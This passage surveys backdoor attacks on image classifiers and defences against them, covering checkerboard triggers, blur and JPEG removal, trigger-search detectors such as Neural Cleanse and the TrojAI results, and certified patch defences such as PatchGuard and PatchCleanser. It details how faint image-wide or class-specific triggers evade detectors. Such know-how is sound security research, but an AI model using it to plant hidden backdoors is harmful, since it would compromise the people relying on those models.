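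Regularity may explain part of that range. A repeating pattern produces the same few responses across the feature map, while the responses to a random pattern vary from place to place and are harder to combine into a clear signal. Networks also often train on slightly shifted copies of their images. Shifting a random pattern puts different values at each position, whereas a checkerboard keeps its alternating structure.

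Colour also affected the success rate. The researchers calculated another pattern from the statistics of the actual CIFAR-10 images, and it succeeded only 10.2% of the time when it could vary separately in red, green and blue. When it had to change all three equally, it came out as a slightly irregular checkerboard and succeeded 93.5% of the time.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Yang and colleagues trained six networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered images. CCT and ViT-Small are transformers and the others are convolutional.

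| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.53% | 98.83% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.55% | 95.72% |
| VGG-16 | 93.06% | 92.13% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.67% | 89.09% |
| CCT | 88.35% | 50.23% |
| ViT-Small | 83.81% | 35.77% |

With 100 altered images, the success rates rose to 76.1% for CCT and 53.6% for ViT-Small. The researchers suggest that transformers learn both the ordinary task and the trigger less well because they need more training data than CIFAR-10 provides. In the table, the networks that classified ordinary images more accurately also learned the backdoor better, which fits this explanation.

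Results from networks pretrained on ImageNet also support this. After further training on the 100 ImageNet classes with 520 altered images, the attack success rate was 84.5% for ConvNeXt-S and 82.1% for ResNet-50, both convolutional networks, and 79.2% for the transformer Swin-T. The gap was much smaller, but the comparison also used different images and a different kind of transformer, so pretraining may not be the only reason.

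ViT-Small has a global receptive field in every layer, but this did not make the image-wide trigger easy to learn, and its success rate was the lowest in the table. A large early stride did not block the pattern in ConvNeXt-S and Swin-T. Both start with separate 4×4 patches, but their learned kernels can encode a checkerboard before aliasing can hide it.

### Blurring and coarser patterns

The checkerboard's fine detail made it easy to learn but also easy to remove. Yang and colleagues tested a 3×3 Gaussian blur, which gives the centre pixel weight $c$ and each neighbour weight $s$ along each axis, with $c + 2s = 1$. In a single-pixel checkerboard, both neighbours have the opposite sign to the centre, so the blur multiplies the pattern's contrast by $c - 2s$ along each axis, or $(c-2s)^2$ in two dimensions. In a checkerboard of 2×2 blocks, one neighbour has the same sign as the centre and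 the other has the opposite sign, so their contributions cancel and $c^2$ of the contrast remains.

The table compares this calculation with the measured success on CIFAR-10. A larger blur setting $\sigma$ spreads the weights more evenly.

| Blur ($\sigma$) | Single pixels: contrast left | Single pixels: success | 2×2 blocks: contrast left | 2×2 blocks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 96.0% | 62% | 43.5% |
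| 1.0 | 1% | 0.7% | 20% | 70.8% |
| 2.0 | 8% | 0.9% | 13% | 51.3% |

The two stronger blurs almost eliminated the effect of the single-pixel pattern and lowered ordinary accuracy by one to two percentage points. The coarser pattern, made of blocks, recovered much of the lost success. However, the researchers altered 100 training images for the blocks and only 20 for the single pixels, so coarseness alone may not explain the recovery. Contrast does not fully explain it either, since the blocks did worst under the weakest blur. The stronger blurs may also have removed photographic detail that competes with the blocks.

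On the ImageNet photographs, the two stronger blurs reduced the single-pixel pattern's success rate to 10–13%. The coarser pattern, which used 650 altered images instead of 520, reached 53–56%.

Attack success can drop abruptly. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 65.1% of the time when each pixel was replaced with the plain mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood, which leaves 11% of the single-pixel checkerboard's contrast, but only 0.9% of the time with the strongest blur, which leaves 8%. JPEG compression had a similar threshold. Success fell from 44.8% at quality 95 to 0.6% at quality 85, where the coarser pattern still reached 47.5%. At its stronger settings, blurring worked far better against the original pattern than the published detection and repair methods that Yang and colleagues tried.

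### Backdoors in the design itself

The backdoors described so far are in a network's learned weights, so discarding those weights and retraining on clean data removes them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) instead built a fixed 3×3 checkerboard detector into the network's design. The detector has no learned weights and connects the image directly to a later layer. After complete retraining, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, although it could not make the network output a label chosen by the attacker. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes other backdoors of this kind that also survive complete retraining.

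### Receptive field as an untested factor

None of these studies varied the receptive field alone. By the usual formula, the last feature maps in the study by Abad and colleagues have receptive fields of 195 pixels in AlexNet, 268 in VGG-19 and about 1,450 in PyTorch's ResNet-152. VGG-19, usually the most vulnerable of the three, has the middle value. But the networks also differ in depth, number of weights, pooling and dropout, any of which could hide an effect of the receptive field.

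## Why methods for finding triggers depend on assumptions about size

Someone who receives a trained network from a stranger may have plenty of ordinary test images, but usually has none that contains the trigger. Trying every possible trigger works only if triggers are tiny. A 3×3 square of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns and fits into a 32×32 image in 900 positions, so there are 460,800 triggers to try. If the trigger can cover the whole image, there are $2^{1024}$. A practical search therefore needs an assumption about what triggers look like, usually that they are small.

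### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) tests for backdoors by assuming that triggers are small. Making a network assign every image to one class normally takes a large change to the images. If the network has a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough to make it choose the attacker's class, so the smallest change that works for that class is no larger than the trigger.

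For each class $t$, the method searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image $x$:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta .$$

The same mask and pattern must work on all the test images. Gradient descent looks for the pair that minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij} .$$

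The first term is the classification loss, which is small when the network $f$ assigns the changed images to class $t$. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of all mask values, so an opaque 4×4 square has a penalty of 16. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that $f$ assigns more than 99% of the changed images to class $t$.

This gives one mask cost $M_t$ per class. The anomaly index measures how far each cost is from the median:

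$$a_t = \frac{|M_t - \text{median}(M)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the class with the smallest mask has an index of 5.9 and the method flags it. If that mask had size 55 instead of 12, it would still be the smallest, but the class's index would be only 1.5 and the network would pass the test.

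In the first tests, on networks that recognised digits, traffic signs and faces, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3 and the clean versions had one below 2. The triggers covered 1% of the image in four networks and 7% in the other two. The method also raised some false alarms about individual classes. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged 23 uninfected classes as well as the infected one. Scanning that network took 5.2 hours, which Wang and colleagues cut to 1.3 by dropping unpromising classes early.

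### Why the penalty favours compact triggers

Every pixel in the mask adds to the loss, so the search drops pixels that are not needed to trigger the network. The recovered triggers were all smaller than the originals.

| Network | Cost of the original trigger | Cost of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
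| Faces, square trigger from the Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger from the Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The Trojan Attack uses triggers designed to excite particular units in the network. In the two networks attacked this way, the recovered trigger differed from the original in appearance and location but still worked more than 97.5% of the time. A recovered trigger is therefore evidence of what the network responds to, but it may differ from the trigger the attacker used.

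This method detects small triggers more easily than large ones. A 3×3 trigger that a person might overlook measures at most 9, which stands out clearly if the triggers found for other classes measure 60 or more. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on 32-pixel traffic signs from 4×4 to 16×16, they could no longer detect it beyond 14×14. The limit was different for other tasks.

| Images | Number of classes | Largest trigger found (share of the image) |
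|---|---|---|
| Digits, 28×28 pixels | 10 | 18% |
| Traffic signs, 32×32 pixels | 43 | 19% |
| Faces, 55×47 pixels | 1,283 | 39% |

Wang and colleagues explain that when there are more classes, forcing every image into an uninfected class takes a larger mask, so a larger trigger can still be an outlier. This limit on trigger size comes from comparing classes with each other, not from the receptive field.

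The mask values for a faint trigger can also add up to a large total if it covers many pixels. Brightening a mid-grey pixel by 10 levels out of 255 takes a white pattern and a mask value of about 0.08. Doing this, or the equivalent darkening, at all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image gives a total of about 80, five times that of an opaque 4×4 square. For a change of 16 levels across a 224×224 image, the total is about 6,300, compared with 576 for an opaque 24×24 square.

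### Backdoors that the search missed

Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on networks backdoored with the checkerboard triggers described in the previous section. The anomaly index was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on the ImageNet photographs, so the method flagged neither. They attribute this to the method's penalty, which steers the search towards a few strongly changed pixels and away from faint changes across the whole image.

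The mask penalty alone may not explain why the method missed the trigger on CIFAR-10. The trigger's penalty of 80 is lower than that of the largest squares the method found on digits, which covered about 140 pixels. The search also has to find a pattern in which neighbouring pixels alternate across the whole image, while the penalty pushes every mask value towards zero.

Abad and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a green square 10 pixels wide on a 128-pixel image, and with their two triggers that cover the whole image, the warping and the pattern that varies between images.

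| Network | Green square | Warping | Varying pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Found, right class | Flagged, class unclear | Flagged, several classes |
| AlexNet | Found, right class | Missed | Flagged, several classes |
| GoogLeNet | Flagged, wrong class | Missed | Missed |
| VGG-19 | Missed | Flagged, class unclear | Flagged, several classes |

Only two of the twelve results are fully correct. In six, the method flagged the network but did not clearly identify the correct class, which is weak evidence that it found the backdoor. If mask sizes in a clean network followed a normal distribution, the method would flag a class by chance in about one in five networks with ten classes.

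Size can't explain why the method missed the square in VGG-19, because it found the same square in ResNet-152 and AlexNet. The two image-wide attacks break another assumption, that one fixed pattern works on every image. Warping moves the image's content, so the change at each pixel depends on the image, and no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), similarly concludes that many reconstruction methods work on reusable patches but work less well when the trigger adapts to the image.

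An attacker can also make the trigger work only on images from one class. The defender then has to search every pair of original and target classes, which for 43 traffic signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues found a backdoor of this kind in a digit network by searching every pair. Planting many backdoors also helps the attacker. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, the small masks were too common to count as outliers, although each was still smaller than the mask of any uninfected class.

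### Detectors that look for other shapes

A defender who expects a different kind of trigger can change the penalty. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) looks for accessories such as sunglasses and hats. It adds a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, because real objects have fewer edges than noise. It then searches a collection of accessory pictures for the best matches to the recovered pattern. An accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five 74% of the time, compared with 66% for the L1 penalty alone and 56% for pasting on every accessory at many positions and sizes.

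Deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all was harder. The method caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues tested only ten networks of each kind, so both rates are rough. They interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors.

The total variation penalty would probably make the checkerboard even harder to find, because it penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which the checkerboard maximises.

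FREAK, a detector from 2023, is designed to find triggers made of fine detail. It changes the strength of different spatial frequencies in an image, measures how the network's highest class score responds, and flags images with unusual responses. In tests by Yang and colleagues with a single-pixel checkerboard trigger, it caught only 49% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 14% of clean ones, although the method seems well suited to such a fine pattern. On the ImageNet photographs, it caught 30% and wrongly flagged 7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard has the right frequency but is too faint to produce the strong response that FREAK relies on.

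False alarms matter a lot when triggers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images contained the checkerboard, FREAK would detect 49 of them and raise about 1,370 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Detection is much easier if the defender knows the exact pattern. The defender can multiply the pixels alternately by +1 and −1 and take the average, which the trigger shifts by up to 10/255, or 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each pixel in an ordinary image varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 1,024 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so the trigger can shift it by more than 12 standard deviations. But this detector misses the coarser checkerboard of 2×2 blocks, because each block contains two pixels with a weight of +1 and two with −1, and their contributions cancel exactly.

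Removing the known pattern was less effective than this calculation might suggest. Yang and colleagues estimated the checkerboard in each CIFAR-10 image and subtracted it, which reduced attack success from 95.7% to 50.0%. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time brought success back to 89.2%. Part of the reason may be that pixels can't become brighter than white or darker than black, so the trigger is weaker in very bright and very dark areas. Subtracting a uniform checkerboard then doesn't cancel it exactly.

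### Methods meant for any trigger

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in the image, so they miss triggers such as a change of style. Their method, FeatureRE, also constrains the trigger's effect on features inside the network. It assumes that the features of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, meaning that they satisfy a particular linear equation.

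*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, gives FeatureRE's detection accuracy as 93% in tests that included both patches and warping. It also describes UNICORN, which learns a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern. A trigger spread over all the pixels may be compact after such a transformation, for example into frequencies. The triggers UNICORN recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight attacks, but this measures how well it reconstructs triggers, not how often it tells backdoored networks from clean ones.

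The checkerboard defeated several detectors that do not look specifically for small patches. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from Yang and colleagues.

| Detector | Sign of a backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | A generated pattern sends most images to one class | No class dominated |
| MM-BD | One class can lead the others by an unusually large margin | p = 0.99 (it flags values below 0.05) |
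| DeBackdoor | A trigger built from preset templates works on at least about 90% of images | The best trigger worked on 7% |
| BARBIE | One class dominates the reconstructed internal features | Caught 2% of backdoored networks, flagged 7.3% of clean ones |
| IBD-PSC | The network stays confident about an image when some of its parameters are scaled up | Caught 2.7% of triggered images, flagged 5.2% of clean ones |

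BARBIE and DeBackdoor are both from 2025. BARBIE and IBD-PSC flagged clean cases more often than backdoored ones, which is worse than random guessing.

MM-BD does not reconstruct a trigger, so the trigger's shape can't directly affect its result. It assumes that a backdoor gives the attacker's class an unusually large margin. In this network the margin was 5.03, within the range of 4.73 to 5.96 for the other classes. The class may have looked normal because so few training images were altered and all were correctly labelled. All these rates were reported by the attack's designers and apply only to this attack, so they don't indicate how well the detectors find ordinary patches.

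### What attribution maps can show

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on the feature maps of one layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $y$ is the score of a class and $N$ is the number of cells, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

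The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of the feature on the class score, and $G$ is the attribution map. In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier, the gradient is the same in every cell. The map of the last layer is then each cell's class score, without the constant term and with negative values set to zero.

Abad and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks whose trigger was a black square in the top-left corner of the image. On triggered images, the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet shifted towards the square. AlexNet's map covered the whole image, which fits its poor performance on the backdoor task. On clean images, the maps for backdoored and clean networks highlighted much the same places. Grad-CAM can therefore help explain a suspicious image, but it is of little use for detecting a backdoor if the defender has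 only clean images.

The map is also coarse, because an effective stride of 32 leaves only 4×4 cells in the last layer for a 128-pixel image. The 10-pixel square takes up about a tenth of a cell's area, so the map can show which corner the square is in but not its outline. A 3×3 trigger takes up less than 1% of a cell. Software usually enlarges the map smoothly to the size of the image, which makes it look more precise than it is. A highlighted cell in ResNet-152 can also respond to pixels far from its own position, which makes the location even less certain.

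Earlier layers give finer maps. After the first stage of ResNet-50, the cells are only 4 pixels apart, so a 224×224-pixel image has 56×56 of them. But features at this depth are mostly simple ones such as edges, and the same edge may support a class in one place and count against it in another. Grad-CAM averages these effects into a single weight per feature, so they can cancel, which makes the finer map a less reliable guide to whether a feature mattered at a given location.

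No layer solves this problem for a trigger that covers the whole image. If every cell contributes a little, the correct map is nearly uniform and does not reveal anything suspicious.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest tests of backdoor detection come from TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. Its test teams built 19,264 networks for images, text and other data, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify the backdoored ones. The image triggers included coloured polygons and colour filters applied to the whole picture, such as sepia. Some polygons activated the backdoor only in a certain position or colour, or on images of a certain class.

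According to Reese and colleagues, the filters were particularly hard to detect because many detectors are designed to find a compact patch. A filter that moves every pixel halfway towards brown adds 0.5 per pixel to the L1 penalty, or about 25,000 for a 224×224-pixel image. As with the checkerboard, the network does not need a wide receptive field to recognise such a filter, since even a 1×1 kernel can respond to the colour shift.

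Reese and colleagues say trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger networks. The main alternative was to look for statistical irregularities in the weights, which requires no assumption about the trigger's shape. This was faster and worked best on small networks when the defender had similar networks for comparison, but it was much less effective on large networks.

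K-Arm improves on the basic search for small masks by tracking how fast each class's mask is shrinking as well as its size, and it concentrates on the most promising classes. In one network, the attacker's class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round of optimisation, so an early decision based on size alone would have missed it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two older methods, one of them Neural Cleanse.

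For object detectors, the ODSCAN method searches only for polygonal triggers, on the grounds that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily change a whole scene. It classified 94% of 594 networks correctly, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. In the two TrojAI rounds on object detection, it scored 0.951 and 0.926, the probability that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. The assumption suited these rounds because their triggers were polygons.

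Gradient searches have a weakness that does not depend on the trigger's size. They work well partly because a typical backdoored network's output changes little when the trigger is slightly wrong, so the search can improve an approximate trigger step by step. GRASP, an attack developed within the programme, evades these searches by altering this behaviour around the trigger, while the trigger keeps working. The white-square detector from earlier sections is an extreme case, since it gives the search no gradient until the square is almost complete.

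False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Clean networks can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search may report these as triggers. A method called Ex-Ray checks whether a recovered trigger merely contains the features that normally distinguish the two classes. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

Adversarial patches can also be mistaken for triggers. In clean object detectors, the search for triggers can find patches that succeed more than half the time, while its reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50–70% of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also considers the detector's confidence in the boxes it mislabels.

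## Limiting what a small patch can do by shrinking the receptive field

A defender can protect a classifier against a patch or trigger without first finding it. If the receptive fields are small, a patch can change only a few of the network's scores, and the defender can combine the scores so that those few cannot decide the answer. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a provable defence in *PatchGuard*.

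### How many windows a patch can reach

Suppose the final units have receptive fields $r$ pixels wide that start $s$ pixels apart, and the patch is $p$ pixels wide. Along a row, a window overlaps the patch if it starts anywhere from $r-1$ pixels before the patch to the patch's last pixel. That gives $p + r - 1$ starting positions, but windows start only at every $s$-th pixel, so the patch can reach at most

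$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

windows along each axis, where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

PatchGuard uses BagNets, the ResNet-50 variants that classify small windows separately. With 17-pixel windows, a stride of 8 and a 31-pixel patch, $w$ is 47/8 rounded up, or 6. The patch can therefore alter 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 windows in a 224-pixel image, about 5%. The original ResNet-50 has a 483-pixel receptive field, so any patch can affect all 49 final units.

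The calculation has to use the full receptive field, because an attacker may exploit pixels that have little influence on ordinary images. It fails for networks with squeeze-and-excitation modules, because these let every pixel affect every later unit.

Small receptive fields alone do not protect a network from patches if it still averages the scores from each window. Xiang and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the network misclassified 99.1% of the attacked images, although 44% of its final units still gave the right class when classified separately. The patch had produced a few extremely large scores, which dominated the average.

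### Masking and the proof

PatchGuard replaces the average with a rule that ignores the strongest evidence for each class. It sets negative scores to zero, removes the $w \times w$ block of units with the highest total for each class, and predicts the class with the largest remaining total. This also removes real evidence from ordinary images, but when Xiang and colleagues removed 6×6 blocks from a BagNet's scores on ImageNette, average accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%.

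For a wrong class, let $t$ be the total score outside the block that the patch can reach, and $e$ the total inside it. The attacker controls $e$ but not $t$, because the units outside have no patch pixels in their receptive fields. The defence removes the block with the highest total, $e'$. The attacker's block is one of the candidates, so $e' \ge e$ and the class ends up with

$$t + e - e' \le t.$$

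At worst, the attacker can reduce every score for the right class in the block to zero. The defence then removes the strongest block from what remains. The defender can therefore calculate a minimum score for the right class from the clean image.

The defender compares this minimum with $t$ for every other class at every position of the block (441 positions in the example above). If the right class wins every comparison, the image has a certificate that no patch of the stated size can change the answer, whatever it contains and wherever it is.

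For example, suppose a row has eight units and a patch can reach two neighbouring ones. The right class scores 5 in every unit and a wrong class scores 1. With a plain sum, the attacker can win by raising one of the wrong class's scores to 100. With masking, the wrong class can total at most 6. The right class starts with 40 and loses 10 to the patch and 10 to the masking, which still leaves 20.

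### Comparison with earlier defences

Clipped BagNets, an earlier defence, squash every score into the range from −1 to 1, so one altered window can put a wrong class ahead of the right one by at most 2. If a patch can reach 36 windows, the remaining windows must give the right class a lead of more than 72 to guarantee a correct prediction. Unlike PatchGuard, this method keeps the altered scores in the sum.

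*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows a classifier one block or band of the image at a time and counts each prediction as a vote. By the formula in *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a patch $m$ pixels wide overlaps $m + b - 1$ vertical bands of width $b$. The ImageNet version uses 25-pixel bands in 299-pixel images, so a 42-pixel patch, about 2% of the area, can alter 66 of the 299 votes. Each altered vote can cut the winning class's lead by two, so the result is certified only if that lead is more than 132 votes.

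Counting votes this way ignores their positions. Suppose eleven adjacent bands vote right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, and a patch can affect three adjacent bands. The count is eight to three, so changing three right votes would make it five to six. But any three adjacent bands include one that is already wrong, so the patch can change at most two right votes, and the worst possible result is six to five. PatchGuard takes position into account and can certify this image.

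The table gives accuracy as a percentage and patch size as a percentage of the image area. PatchGuard's ordinary accuracy is for the 2% and 2.4% settings. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports the figures for BagCert, a later defence that combines a modified BagNet with voting.

| Defence | ImageNet, ordinary | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | CIFAR-10, ordinary | Certified, 0.4% patch | Certified, 2.4% |
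|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with a BagNet | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 83.9 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| PatchGuard with bands | 43.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 84.2 | 44.2 | 9.3 |
| Band smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 83.9 | 68.9 | 56.2 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 27.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 86.0 | 72.9 | 60.0 |

Masking improved on both older methods, but some of the improvement came from training. With ordinary training, PatchGuard certified only 13.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. When Xiang and colleagues hid the strongest evidence for the right class while training the BagNet, the figure rose to 26.0% with the same receptive field.

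### How small the windows should be

Smaller windows limit the patch's influence more but leave each unit with less of the image to use. PatchGuard's results with three BagNets show both effects. The second column gives the result of the window formula for a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, and the others give accuracy as a percentage.

| Window (pixels) | Windows a patch can alter | ImageNette, ordinary | ImageNette, certified (2% patch) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, certified (6.2% patch) |
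|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25 of 729 | 91.8 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 37.5 |
| 17 | 36 of 676 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 26.8 |
| 33 | 64 of 576 | 96.3 | 86.0 | 87.9 | 20.6 |

On ImageNette, the stronger protection of the 9-pixel windows does not make up for their loss of accuracy on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, however, they certify nearly twice as many images against the larger patch as the 33-pixel windows do.

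Accuracy falls much more on the full ImageNet. In the PatchGuard experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 76.1% accurate, the undefended BagNet 56.5% and the defended one 54.6%. Nearly all the loss therefore came from using a BagNet, not from the masking. Better training can recover part of it. In *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a BagNet with the same 17-pixel windows reached 67.3% with a newer training method, while ResNet-50 reached 80.1%.

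### Masking the image instead

PatchCleanser avoids this loss by masking the image, so it works with any classifier, whatever its receptive field. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, it uses a 6×6 grid of overlapping masks by default, and the paper's formula makes each mask 64 pixels wide. At least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

The method first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all 36 doubly masked copies get the same answer as the copy with one mask, the method returns that answer. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

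An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The proof compares the attacked image with these masked clean versions:

- At least one first mask hides the patch. That copy is identical to a masked clean image, so its label is right, and the 36 copies can't all agree on a wrong label.
- A copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label.
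- If the majority is wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch disagrees with it. All its second-round answers are right, so the method returns the right label.

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser was 83.9% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, which was higher than PatchGuard's accuracy without any attack.

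The defender still has to assume a size and shape for the patch. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than assumed, but assuming a larger patch means fewer images can be certified. PatchCleanser can use six sets of masks to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, but on 500 ImageNet images this reduced certified accuracy to 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone.

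### Trading accuracy for speed

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network many times. PatchCURE gives only the early layers small receptive fields and runs them once. It then applies PatchCleanser's double masking to the resulting feature map and reruns only the later layers. The window formula determines how much of the feature map each mask must cover.

One version restricts a transformer's attention to seven vertical bands, each 32 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch can overlap at most two of them. The table shows ImageNet results against a patch covering 2% of the image.

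| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet with 17-pixel windows | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| PatchCURE, bands in all 12 attention layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, bands in the first 6 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
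| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its own paper, which used extra training data. The BagNet in the table has the same window size as PatchGuard's network but certifies 18 percentage points more images, so PatchGuard's weak results were partly due to its training and its way of combining the scores.

Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the right answer. When PatchCURE could raise an alarm instead of answering, the version with bands in every layer certified 64.7% of images at almost the same speed. But an attacker can then prevent the system from answering.

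### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy, 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 84.5% ordinary accuracy. CertMask uses a single round of masks, placed so that six of them each hide the whole patch, wherever it is. By the paper's formula, this takes 1,176 masked copies of each image. PatchCleanser needs 36 for most clean images and about 1,300 at worst.

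CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the final vote gives the right label. When the masked copies disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does. If a seventh copy also gives the right label, perhaps because its mask hides most of the patch, the right label no longer appears exactly six times, and a more common wrong label can win. Without a further argument, CertMask's 75.5% is not a guarantee of the same kind as PatchCleanser's.

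*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still treats PatchCURE as the best masking defence. In its tests on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, PatchCURE had 81.4% ordinary accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy, compared with 71.4% and 41.2% for a smoothing defence. For detection, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended certificates to images that the classifier mislabels or whose masked copies get different labels.

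Small receptive fields are still competitive when speed matters. PatchCURE's fastest transformer runs about as fast as an undefended one, while PatchCleanser's fastest version is about 15 times slower. When computing time matters less, masking the image is more accurate and certifies more images.

### Do the certificates cover backdoor triggers?

The proofs hold for a fixed network and any patch content, regardless of how its weights were set, so they also apply when the patch contains a compact trigger. If the trigger fits inside the assumed patch and the clean image has a certificate, the defended network will still give the right answer, even if an attacker trained it to respond to that trigger.

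This follows from the theorems, but the PatchGuard paper did not test it and left triggers planted during training to future work. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) similarly argues that certification against small changes also protects against backdoors that amount to such changes, but not against physical backdoors or semantic ones, whose triggers are meaningful features of the scene.

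A 3×3 trigger can reach at most nine of the 676 windows in a BagNet with 17-pixel windows. A poisoned network could learn to give those nine windows scores for the attacker's class that are large enough to dominate an average. PatchGuard's masking would limit the effect of those scores as it does for any other patch.

Poisoning could still reduce the number of images that get a certificate. In an extreme case, the attacker could use a blank square like PatchCleanser's masks as the trigger. Every masked copy would then get the attacker's label, and no image from another class would get a certificate. But the defended network would also mislabel ordinary images, so the defender would notice.

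A defender can measure certified accuracy on clean, labelled images without knowing the trigger, which is a major advantage over searching for it. The defender still has to assume a maximum trigger size. If a suspect network has a certified accuracy of 60%, a compact trigger up to that size can succeed on at most 40% of those test images.

In use, the defender may see only the triggered image, not the clean one. *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) proves that earlier masking methods can't certify such an image if the patch has changed the network's answer. These methods require the network to give the same answer for every masked copy as for the unmasked image, but the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer.

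MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. In a test with real 16-pixel adversarial patches on ImageNet, it returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images the patches had made the network mislabel. PatchCURE certified none of them. By the same reasoning as before, MRCert's guarantee should also cover compact triggers, but the test did not include them.

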